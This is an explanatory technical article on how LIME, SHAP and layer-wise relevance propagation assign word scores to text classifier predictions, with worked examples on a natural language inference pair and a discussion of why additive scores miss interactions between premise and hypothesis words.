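# LIME, SHAP and LRP as explanations of text classifiers, and their limits for sentence-pair reasoning

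## Token scores and sentence-pair classification

A text classifier sorts pieces of text into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam. Many classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell why a network made a decision by reading those numbers. Feature attribution methods try to explain the decision afterwards by giving each word of the input a score for its part in the output. Software usually shows these scores as coloured highlights on the text. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) compute the scores by removing words and comparing the outputs. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) computes them by working backwards through the network from the output to the words.

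Large language models can classify text, but small dedicated classifiers are still used, typically for jobs such as spam filtering and safety checks. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, puts the response time of a specialised model at 10 to 70 milliseconds, compared with half a second to five seconds for a language model that writes out its answer.

### From tokens to a label

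BERT, a network from Google, is a convenient standard case (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). It first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smaller version) for each token and adds a second vector for the token's position. The vectors then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates every token's vector with information from all the others, so the vector for "bank" differs depending on whether "river" or "loan" is nearby. A special classification token begins every input, and its vector after the last layer serves as a summary of the whole text.

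Only the last step is new for each task. The classifier holds one row of weights per class, multiplies the summary vector by each row, and so gets one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

With three classes and logits of 2, 0 and 0, the first class gets a probability of about 0.79 and the other two about 0.11 each. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

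To explain the label, an analyst has to choose between explaining a class's logit and explaining its probability. The probability can fall because the class's own logit fell or because another class's logit rose, and only the logits distinguish the two cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, uses the logit, while many studies that remove words use the probability. Below, f(x) is the chosen score for the input text x.

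### Scores for a single prediction

A local explanation concerns one prediction on one input. A word that counted for a lot in one review may count for nothing in the next. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat such an explanation as a second, much simpler model g that imitates f near the text in question. Its inputs are switches: zᵢ is 1 when token i is present and 0 when it is missing. In an additive explanation, g is a plain sum:

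g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

The number φᵢ is the attribution score of token i, positive if the token raises the output and negative if it lowers it. φ₀ is the output when every token is missing. Lundberg and Lee found that six existing methods, including LIME and LRP, share this form but compute the φ's differently. The formula has no term for the joint effect of two tokens, which matters a good deal for sentence pairs.

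"Missing" needs a definition, and the baseline provides it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from the way people assign blame: to say that something caused an outcome, one compares the outcome with what would have happened without it. The baseline x′ is the input that plays the part of "without it". For images they suggest a black picture, and for text a row of vectors filled with zeros. A text made up entirely of mask tokens, BERT's placeholder for a hidden word, is another option. Completeness is the requirement that the scores account for the whole distance from the baseline to the actual output:

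φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness is called efficiency in the literature on Shapley values, the game-theoretic idea behind SHAP. LRP has a similar property called conservation, which means that each layer passes on exactly the total relevance it received. LIME's scores need not satisfy completeness.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, f = x₁x₂, at the point where both equal 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients (the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose) gives each input a score of one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second input 1. Both pairs of scores sum to 1, as completeness requires, but each compares the same prediction with a different baseline, so readers need to know the baseline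 to interpret a score.

The simplest score of all is leave-one-out: delete one token, run the model again, and record the drop.

sᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i)

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied this idea to sentences from film reviews, using the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. Some words had negative scores. In the strongly positive sentence "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", "bonehead" scored −0.82, meaning the model gave the correct label a higher probability without it. Li and colleagues used such cases to find out what confuses a model. Analysts more often measure the drop for the label the model predicted, right or wrong, as in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018). A negative score then marks a word that counted against the prediction.

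Leave-one-out is still in use. *AISA* (2026), which classifies narratives from highway construction, applies it to the softmax probability and interprets a score near zero as a sign that the prediction did not depend on the word. But a word can score near zero even when the prediction does depend on it. If a review contains both "superb" and "magnificent", deleting either one may change nothing because the other is still there. Leave-one-out can also give inputs too much credit. In the multiplication example, deleting either input takes the output from 1 to 0, so each gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 2 although the output only rose by 1, so leave-one-out does not satisfy completeness.

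### Natural language inference

In natural language inference (NLI), the task is to label how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, relate. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if neither holds. Because the label depends on both sentences together, it is harder to picture as a tally of good and bad words than the verdict of a film review.

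The same premise can be paired with hypotheses that are entailed, neutral or contradictory. For a caption about children smiling and waving at a camera, *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) lists "There are children present" as an entailment, "They are smiling at their parents" as neutral and "The kids are frowning" as a contradiction. From here on, the contradiction is the running example, as worded in *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference* (Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues, 2019). The premise is "Children smiling and waving at a camera" and the hypothesis is "The kids are frowning".

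Even this pair assumes that both sentences describe the same children, since some children could smile at a camera while others, somewhere else, frown. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, discuss this problem using one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if they are about the same boat. To address it, they tied both sentences to one scene. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for one new caption that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. "The kids" are therefore the children in the photograph at the moment it was taken.

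The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 pairs from about 2,500 workers. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%. Agreement was weakest on neutral pairs, so some of a model's apparent errors on them are arguably matters of opinion.

Photo captions are short and concrete, and they rarely involve time, belief or possibility. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced a second corpus, MultiNLI or MNLI, to cover what captions leave out. Its 433,000 pairs come from ten kinds of English, including government reports, fiction and telephone calls. Only five of the ten appear in the training data, so researchers can test a model on both familiar ("matched") and unfamiliar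 ("mismatched") kinds of text. MNLI was much harder than SNLI for models at the time. One network, ESIM, reached 86.7% accuracy when trained and tested on SNLI, but 72.3% when trained on MNLI and tested on the matched part. Both corpora are still in use, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) evaluates large language models on them.

### Two sentences in one model

There are two main ways to feed a sentence pair to a classifier. The first is joint encoding. BERT takes the classification token, the premise, a separator token, the hypothesis and another separator as one sequence, and adds a learned vector to each token's vector to mark which sentence the token came from. Self-attention then runs across the whole sequence, so the vector for "frowning" can include information from "smiling" from the first layer onwards. *Multi-Perspective Inferrer* (2019) describes self-attention in this setting as what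 aligns the tokens of the two sentences.

In separate encoding, the model reduces each sentence to a single vector before comparing the two. Bowman and colleagues ran each sentence through its own copy of the same network, got a vector of 100 numbers for each, and passed the two vectors to a small classifier. Their best network of this kind reached 77.6% on SNLI. Like every other model they tried, it wrongly judged that "A man bit a dog" follows from a premise in which a German shepherd bites a man. Later versions give the classifier more than the two vectors. The design that Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) use in *e-SNLI* adds their entry-by-entry difference and product. The model of Thorne and colleagues falls between separate and joint encoding, because it encodes the sentences separately and then computes an alignment weight for every premise token with every hypothesis token.

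The study by Bowman and colleagues included an older kind of model, which had a separate feature for each pair of words, one from the premise and one from the hypothesis, that shared a part of speech. In such a model, the pair "smiling" and "frowning" can have its own weight, which an analyst can look up. A neural network spreads whatever it has learned about the pair across its layers, so an attribution method has to infer it.

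### What a highlight should show

To learn how people justify SNLI labels, Camburu and colleagues showed crowd workers a sentence pair with its label and asked them to highlight the words they thought essential, then write an explanation using those words. Workers had to highlight at least one word in each sentence for a contradiction and at least one in the premise for an entailment. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. The resulting dataset, e-SNLI, has one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. According to *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025), workers highlighted about 18% of the words, and a large part of those were nouns, verbs and adjectives.

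A token explanation of the running example consists of eleven numbers, seven for the premise and four for the hypothesis, if the tokens are whole words. Most readers would expect high scores for "smiling" and "frowning", perhaps smaller scores for "children" and "kids", and scores near zero for "at" and "a".

If a method produces exactly that highlight, its explanation is plausible, meaning that it agrees with the reasons people would give. It may still not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on keeping the two properties separate and warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people will believe it.

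*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that a simple classifier given only the hypotheses, without the premises, chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI pairs and a little over half of MNLI pairs. Always guessing the same label would get about half that score on SNLI. The classifier could do this because crowd workers used words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" mostly in hypotheses that contradict the premise. A cue that predicts the label without the reasoning the task is meant to require is called a shortcut. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports 72% accuracy on SNLI for a BERT classifier given only hypotheses, and finds similar cues in pairs written by language models.

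A hypothesis-only classifier might label the running example a contradiction solely because of "frowning". A highlight on "smiling" and "frowning" would look right to almost any reader, even though the classifier never received "smiling" as input. Its output would stay the same if the premise were "Children frowning at a camera", and leave-one-out would give every word of the premise a score of exactly zero. A classifier that receives both sentences may rely on the same shortcut to some unknown degree, which readers cannot judge from how convincing the highlight looks. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg hold that agreement with human highlights, including those in e-SNLI, can measure only plausibility.

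Even if every score were faithful, token scores would still not explain how the words are connected. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) points out that the highlighted words in e-SNLI are a by-product of the written explanations, and counts them as part of an explanation but not a complete one. For the running example, a worked answer in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) gives the reason for the label in one line: "One cannot be smiling and frowning at the same time." That sentence connects the two words, whereas a highlight only marks them, and the reader supplies the connection without noticing.

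A reader would want an explanation of this prediction to give evidence that the model contrasted "smiling" with "frowning" and identified "the kids" as the children in the premise. Thorne and colleagues reached a similar view after scoring the words of each sentence in turn. They wrote that the explanation should come from comparing tokens in pairs because the label depends so strongly on both sentences. An additive explanation does not score any of the 28 pairs of one premise word and one hypothesis word in the running example.

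## How LIME and SHAP score words by removing them

Leave-one-out removes one word at a time, so it misses words that duplicate each other. LIME and SHAP remove many words at once, in many combinations, and fit one set of scores to all the outputs. With either method, an analyst only has to send texts to the classifier and collect its outputs, so the same code can explain a neural network, a decision tree or a commercial service whose owner keeps the model secret.

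### LIME step by step

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) bases LIME on the idea that a complicated classifier may behave simply in a small neighbourhood around an input. Eleven numbers may describe fairly well how BERT's output changes after small edits to one sentence pair, which Ribeiro and colleagues call local fidelity. The same numbers cannot summarise how BERT treats every possible pair.

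LIME explains one label at a time. For the label "contradiction" in the running example ("Children smiling and waving at a camera", "The kids are frowning"), the steps are:

1. Give each of the eleven words a switch, with 1 for present and 0 for missing. The original pair is then a row of eleven ones.
2. Make several thousand copies of the pair, each with some words deleted at random.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of contradiction.
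4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the recorded probabilities from the switches, with the heavily weighted copies counting most. The coefficient of each switch is the attribution score of its word.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how the standard software chooses which words to delete. For each copy, it first draws the number of words to delete, with every number from one to eleven equally likely, and then picks the words. Turning off a word's switch deletes every occurrence of that word. This makes no difference in the running example, where no word occurs twice. But hypotheses often reuse words from the premise, and if an analyst passes the two sentences to LIME as one string, a word such as "boy" that occurs in both gets a single score. That score cannot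 show which occurrence the model relied on or whether the model matched the two.

In symbols, LIME chooses the linear formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over all the copies. Here z is a copy's row of switches, f(z) is the classifier's output for that copy, g(z) is the formula's prediction and π(z) is the copy's weight. The last term, Ω(g), is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if the formula uses at most K words and to infinity if it uses more, which caps the explanation at K words. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so they pick K words with the lasso, a kind of regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then fit those words' coefficients by weighted least squares.

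The weight comes from a function that statisticians call a kernel:

π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²)

D(z) is the distance between the copy and the original, and the width σ controls how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. For text, D(z) is usually the cosine distance between the two rows of switches, which equals 1 − √(k/n) when k of n words remain. At the software's default width, a copy of the running example gets a weight of 0.98 with one word missing, 0.58 with five missing, and 0.02 with ten missing. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the weight depends only on the number of missing words. A copy without "a" therefore gets the same weight as a copy without "frowning", although only the second deletion changes the meaning much.

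To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and logistic regressions on product reviews, limiting each classifier to at most ten words per review so that they knew which words it used. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. A greedy procedure that removed words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because changing a single word often didn't change a tree's output. Mardaoui and Garreau later proved that if a classifier only checks whether one particular word is present, LIME with enough copies gives that word a score of 1 and every other word 0. They also proved that if a classifier's output is the sum of two simpler models' outputs, its LIME scores are approximately the sums of theirs, which helps with random forests and other models that add up many small parts.

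### What LIME found in the newsgroup classifier

The best-known demonstration in the 2016 paper concerns a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, that sorts messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". Its inputs are single words. It appears trustworthy because it correctly classified 94% of the messages it had not seen in training.

LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. Ribeiro and colleagues found "Posting" in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those messages were in the atheism group, so the classifier had learned to use the word as a shortcut. Deleting the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

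On a fresh test set of 819 web pages from each class, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A second version, trained without many of the words that do not carry over to other texts, did worse on the newsgroup messages (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Someone who looked only at the newsgroup accuracy would have chosen the first version, which generalizes less well.

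The demonstration is convincing, but it is also about the easiest case for an additive explanation. The shortcut consisted of individual words that each pointed to one class regardless of the rest of the message. A list of word scores is the natural way to describe such a fault, but a contradiction between two sentences has a different structure.

### How the number of copies and the kernel width change the scores

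LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same text can give different scores. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran it 100 times on each of several newsgroup messages and recorded the words it selected. For one message about cryptography, it selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. For another message, with the same 92%-accurate classifier, it selected mostly uninformative words. On messages about Christianity and atheism, the selection could also change from run to run. A user who saw only the first message would think much better of both LIME and the classifier.

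The obvious remedy is to make more copies. LIME makes 5,000 by default, and in 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a random forest of 1,000 trees with that many in under three seconds on a laptop. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) tried between 1,000 and 7,000 copies on BERT and two related networks and compared each explanation with the one from the default setting. The average similarity was 84% and 82% on two collections of shorter texts, and 71.5% on film reviews from IMDB. Each explanation presumably used fresh random copies, so these figures also include ordinary variation between runs. The results still favour using at least about 4,000 copies, because below that even small changes in the number gave noticeably different explanations of the film reviews, while above it the explanations became more stable. Burger and colleagues also warn that an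 earlier study made LIME look worse than it is by using only 500.

Long texts need more copies because they have more coefficients to estimate. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows, but their proof requires a number of copies that grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. This requirement is far too pessimistic in practice. In their experiments on reviews with about 30 distinct words, the scores from 100 runs with the default 5,000 copies were close to the theoretical values.

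The kernel width is a harder problem because it changes the values on which the scores settle, so extra copies cannot help. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the score of the word "came" in one text at a range of widths and found that it was negative at about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled reason for the default width of 0.25. The documentation of ELI5, a software package with its own version of LIME for text, also warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can produce opposite explanations.

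Both explanations can be correct, since they measure different things. A narrow kernel measures what happens when one or two words disappear from the full text, while a wide one measures the word's average effect in texts of all lengths. Zhang and colleagues showed the contrast on artificial numerical data for which they knew the right answer. Three features determined which of six regions a data point belonged to, and a different set of features determined its label within each region. In several regions, LIME at its default width mostly picked the three features that determined the region. When they made the neighbourhood ten times smaller for a point in one of those regions, LIME found the features that determined the label there.

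A kernel can also be too narrow. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) studied LIME on images, where the switches turn patches of the picture on and off. With 20 patches and the default width for images, a copy with half its patches missing has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, so almost no copy influences the fit. The software's small penalty on large coefficients, normally negligible, then pushes all the scores towards zero. Two runs with more than 16,000 copies each still disagreed on most of the important patches. Tan and colleagues solve this by drawing copies close to the original more often, instead of drawing them evenly and giving most of them almost no weight. The problem is smaller for text. At the default width for text, a copy with half its words missing still has a weight of about 0.5, so the variation that Burger and colleagues measured probably has some other cause, which they leave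 open.

*Green LIME* describes the choice of width as still under discussion. A survey of LIME variants lists fidelity and stability among LIME's main difficulties.

According to *Green LIME* (2025), a sensible width is hard to choose because it depends on how sharply the classifier's output bends near the text, and an analyst who already knew that would have little need for LIME. Knab, Marton and colleagues wrote the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) because the number of proposed repairs had become confusing. According to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), LIME remains popular because it works with any model and runs faster than an exact SHAP calculation. Some newer variants change the copies instead of the weights. Deleting random words leaves broken text, so *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model write a fluent sentence for each row of switches.

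### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are a rule of thumb. They instead specify properties that the scores should have and work out which scores have them. These scores are given by a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for a problem in game theory, which is how a team should divide its earnings when some members contributed more than others and some were useful only in combination. In a text, the words are the team and the model's output is the earnings.

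Two words are enough to show how it works. Keep the other nine words of the running example in place, switch only "smiling" and "frowning" on and off, and suppose that a classifier gives these scores for contradiction:

| Words present | Contradiction score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "smiling" only | 0 |
| "frowning" only | 0.2 |
| both | 1.0 |

The numbers are invented but plausible. "Frowning" raises the score slightly on its own, as it would in a classifier with a weak hypothesis-only shortcut, but most of the score appears only when both words are present.

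Leave-one-out removes one word at a time from the full text. Removing "smiling" lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.2, so "smiling" gets 0.8. Removing "frowning" lowers it from 1.0 to 0, so "frowning" gets 1.0. The two words' scores add up to 1.8, which is more than the full text's score of 1.0.

Shapley's method builds the text up from nothing, one word at a time, and credits each word with the rise that it causes on arrival. This rise is the word's marginal contribution, and it depends on who came first. If "smiling" arrives first, it adds 0, and "frowning" then adds 1.0. If "frowning" arrives first, it adds 0.2, and "smiling" then adds 0.8. Neither order has a better claim than the other, so the Shapley value is the average over both:

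- "smiling": (0 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.4
- "frowning": (1.0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6

These add up to 1.0, as they should.

With n words there are n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), but many of them give the same comparison. What word i adds on arrival depends only on the set S of words already present, and not on the order in which they came. The words in S can arrive in |S|! different orders, where |S| is the number of words in S, and the words after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Collecting equal terms gives the usual formula:

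φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present.

The Shapley value is the only way of sharing the output among the words that has four properties. The first, called efficiency or completeness, is that the scores add up to exactly the output minus the baseline output. This holds because the steps from the empty text to the full text add up to that difference in any one order, so their average over the orders does too. The second, symmetry, is that two words get equal scores if they make the same difference in every context. The third is that a word that never makes any difference gets zero. The fourth is that if the output is the sum of two models' outputs, each word's score is the sum of its scores in the two models.

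Lundberg and Lee give a version of this result for explanations. Their most important condition, consistency, compares two models. If a word adds at least as much to the second model's output as to the first's, whatever other words are present, its score must not be lower in the second. They prove that Shapley values are the only scores in an additive explanation that satisfy both consistency and completeness. LIME sets its weights heuristically, so it must sometimes violate one of the two.

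Shapley values also give credit to words that repeat the same evidence, which leave-one-out fails to do. If either "superb" or "magnificent" alone raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding the other changes nothing, leave-one-out gives both words zero, while the Shapley value gives each 0.5.

The uniqueness result shows which scores to use if one wants additive scores with these properties, but it leaves open whether any list of separate scores suits the model. It also depends on v(S), so the analyst must define the model's output "when only the words in S are present". Sarpong and Commey list three common definitions: replace the missing features with a fixed reference value, average over replacements from some reference distribution, or average only over replacements that fit the features still present. The last two agree when the features are independent, which words in a sentence never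 are. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the third option but treat the features as independent when they calculate it. Two analysts can therefore report different SHAP values for the same text.

### KernelSHAP

Averaging over orders looks very different from fitting a line to randomly shortened texts. Lundberg and Lee's main technical result is that the second procedure can produce the first. KernelSHAP, the method they derive from it, uses LIME's regression with no complexity penalty and with these weights for a copy that keeps k of n words:

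π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

C(n, k) is the number of different copies that keep k words. When k is 0 or n, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. The linear formula must therefore match the model exactly on the empty text and the full text, which guarantees completeness.

Between these extremes, SHAP's weights are quite unlike LIME's. The comparison below, for the eleven words of the running example, uses SHAP's combined weight for all copies with a given number of words. It uses LIME's weight for a single copy, because LIME draws each number of words equally often.

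| Words kept | LIME, default width | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original text. KernelSHAP gives a copy with only one word left as much weight as a copy with only one word missing, so it is not local in LIME's sense. The weights are symmetric because SHAP averages over all the orders in which words can be added, and a word is as likely to be added first as last.

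In the two-word example, the regression is short enough to do by hand. The exact match on the empty text sets the constant φ₀ to 0, and the match on the full text means that the two scores add up to 1.0. The two copies with one word each have equal weights, so the remaining task is to minimise

(0 − φ_smiling)² + (0.2 − φ_frowning)²

Replacing φ_frowning with 1 − φ_smiling turns the second square into (φ_smiling − 0.8)². The total is smallest when φ_smiling is 0.4, halfway between 0 and 0.8, which leaves 0.6 for "frowning". The value 0.4 is the average of what "smiling" adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes last, so the regression gives the Shapley value.

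Other weights on the same four outputs give other results:

| Method | "smiling" | "frowning" | Constant | Prediction with both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.8 | 1.0 | none | none |
| KernelSHAP | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Linear fit, LIME's default weights | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 1.0 |

With equal weights, the two coefficients equal the Shapley values, but the constant is −0.2. The formula therefore predicts 0.8 for the full text and does not account for all of the model's output of 1.0. The coefficients and Shapley values always match for two words but can differ for more. For example, if three words raise the output from 0 to 1 only when all three are present, each has a Shapley value of one third, but an equally weighted fit gives each a coefficient of one quarter.

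The last row uses each of the four copies once, with LIME's default weights and no penalty. The empty copy has a weight of only 0.0003, so it has almost no effect on the fit, which passes through the other three points and gives the leave-one-out scores as coefficients. The kernel alone doubles the score of "smiling". The kernel width changes the scores in the same way when there are more words, but the effect is milder because LIME then has many copies at intermediate distances.

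### What it costs, and the shortcuts for text

Each word can be present or missing, so a text of n words has 2ⁿ possible copies, and computing an exact Shapley value requires the model's output on all of them. That takes 2,048 runs of the model for eleven words, which is feasible, but more than a billion for thirty.

One way to estimate the Shapley values is to add the words one by one in random orders and average how much each word raises the model's output. Another is to run KernelSHAP's regression on a sample of the copies. Lundberg and Lee compared the two methods on two decision trees, one using all 10 of its features and the other using 3 of 100, and repeated every estimate 200 times. KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model to reach a given accuracy, because every copy helps to estimate all the scores. In the same comparison, LIME's scores could settle on values clearly different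 from the Shapley values.

Later work improved the choice of copies. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) proves that a number of model runs growing only slightly faster than n is enough to get close to the best possible fit. The method draws the number of words to keep, with every number from 1 to n − 1 equally likely, and then draws a random set of that size. LIME has always drawn its copies in nearly the same way. The advantage over ordinary KernelSHAP was greatest with many features and few runs. For neural networks, faster variants such as Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP replace most of the runs with a backward pass.

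For text, the SHAP software package has a method that groups neighbouring tokens into a tree, splitting the text into two parts, then splitting each part again, down to single tokens. The method first divides the credit between the two largest parts, then divides each part's share in the same way down the tree. Game theorists call the results Owen values. With a balanced tree, the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of tokens instead of exponentially. Owen values equal Shapley values for a linear model, but in general they depend on the tree, because the method never tests most combinations of words from different branches.

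The SHAP package's example *Multi-Input Text Explanation* applies this method to NLI, using an SNLI pair with the premise "A boy is jumping on skateboard in the middle of a red bridge" and the hypothesis "The boy skates down the sidewalk". A version of Facebook's BART trained on MNLI gives contradiction a probability of 99.95%. The example joins the sentences into one string of 27 tokens, including separators and markers. An exact calculation would take about 134 million runs of the model.

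The scores explain the log-odds of contradiction, the logarithm of its probability divided by the combined probability of the other two labels. The log-odds rise from −1.5 with everything hidden to 7.7 for the full pair, and the scores add up to the difference of 9.2. The premise accounts for about 3.1 of this and the hypothesis for about 6.1. The words "the" and "sidewalk" in the hypothesis have the highest scores, 1.516 each.

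We would expect "sidewalk" to matter more than "the", but the two tokens have the same score because they form a group, and the method stopped before dividing the group's credit between them. Likewise, every token in "A boy is jumping on skateboard" has a score of −0.185. The word "skates" is split into two tokens in different groups: "sk" shares a score of 0.215 with "The" and "boy", and "ates" shares 0.881 with "down". SHAP's *Partition explainer*, an older documentation page, defends this behaviour on the grounds that it makes sense to give credit to a continuous piece of text. That is reasonable for "a red bridge", but less reasonable for part of a verb, such as "ates". A reader who sees only the coloured highlights cannot tell a score that the method worked out for one token from an equal share of a group's score.

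In this example's tree, the premise and hypothesis are separate branches that meet only at the top. So "bridge" and "sidewalk", presumably the words that make the pair a contradiction, never form a group of their own, although "bridge" is grouped with the full stop after it.

### Where the joint effect goes

In the two-word example, "smiling" alone adds nothing to the contradiction score and "frowning" alone adds 0.2. If their effects simply added up, the score with both words would be 0.2. It is 1.0, and the remainder is the interaction:

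1.0 − 0 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.8

The Shapley value of 0.4 for "smiling" is its separate effect of 0 plus half of the interaction, and the value of 0.6 for "frowning" is its separate effect of 0.2 plus the other half. For any number of words, a word's Shapley value equals its separate effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. That share is half of each interaction between two words, a third of each interaction among three, and so on.

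LIME divides joint effects in a similar way. Consider a classifier that outputs 1 when two particular words are both present and 0 otherwise. If the text is long and the kernel is wide, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give each of these words a coefficient about 0.5 higher than that of any other word.

An equal split is a fair way to share credit, and people seem to find it natural. Lundberg and Lee told 30 people about an imaginary sickness score, which is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. They asked how much each symptom contributes when the patient has both. The answers agreed much better with SHAP, which gives each symptom 1, than with the scores of the other methods. But a SHAP score doesn't measure the effect of removing a symptom. If the fever went away, the sickness score would rise from 2 to 5, even though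 the fever's SHAP score is positive. Each symptom has a separate effect of 5, and the interaction is −8. SHAP adds half of the interaction to each symptom's effect, which leaves 1.

The same thing happens to "smiling". Its score of 0.4 makes the word look like evidence of contradiction on its own, but in this model it has no effect without "frowning". Suppose a second classifier outputs 0.4 for "smiling" alone, 0.6 for "frowning" alone and 1.0 for both. It treats the words as separate clues and never compares them, yet SHAP gives it the same scores, 0.4 and 0.6, with the same baseline and total. The two classifiers differ only in their outputs for the copies with one word missing. KernelSHAP runs the model on those copies but leaves the outputs out of its explanation.

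## How LRP and integrated gradients score words by a backward pass

LIME and SHAP need only a classifier's outputs, but they often need hundreds or thousands of them for a single text. An analyst with access to the network itself can get scores with much less computation. When BERT classifies a text, each of its neurons computes a number. LRP uses those numbers to score the tokens in a single backward pass, from the network's output to its input. Integrated gradients usually takes between 20 and 300 backward passes.

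### Sharing out the output layer by layer

LRP dates from 2015 and began as a method for image classifiers. It treats the number to be explained, usually a class's logit, as a quantity of relevance. It divides this relevance among the neurons of the last layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it, and so on down to the input. By the conservation principle, every layer has the same total:

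Σ R(input) = … = Σ R(last layer) = f(x)

Most of BERT's layers are linear, which means that each neuron j adds up its inputs xᵢ, multiplied by learned weights wᵢⱼ, plus a constant bⱼ known as the bias. If zⱼ is the result, the standard way to divide the neuron's relevance Rⱼ is the epsilon rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)) ] × Rⱼ

An input that supplied a third of a neuron's value gets a third of the neuron's relevance. The small number ε matters only when the contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 5 and −4.99 add up to 0.01, so without ε a relevance of 1 would be split into scores of 500 and −499.

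As an example, take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂
h₂ = 2x₁ − x₂
y = 2h₁ + h₂

With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, both hidden neurons have the value 3 and the output is 9. LRP works backwards from the output. h₁ contributed 6 of the 9 and h₂ contributed 3, so those are their relevances. x₁ contributed two thirds of h₁'s value and x₂ one third, so h₁'s relevance of 6 splits into 4 and 2. The contributions to h₂ were 4 and −1, so its relevance of 3 splits into 4 and −1. In total, x₁ gets 8 and x₂ gets 1, which add up to the output of 9.

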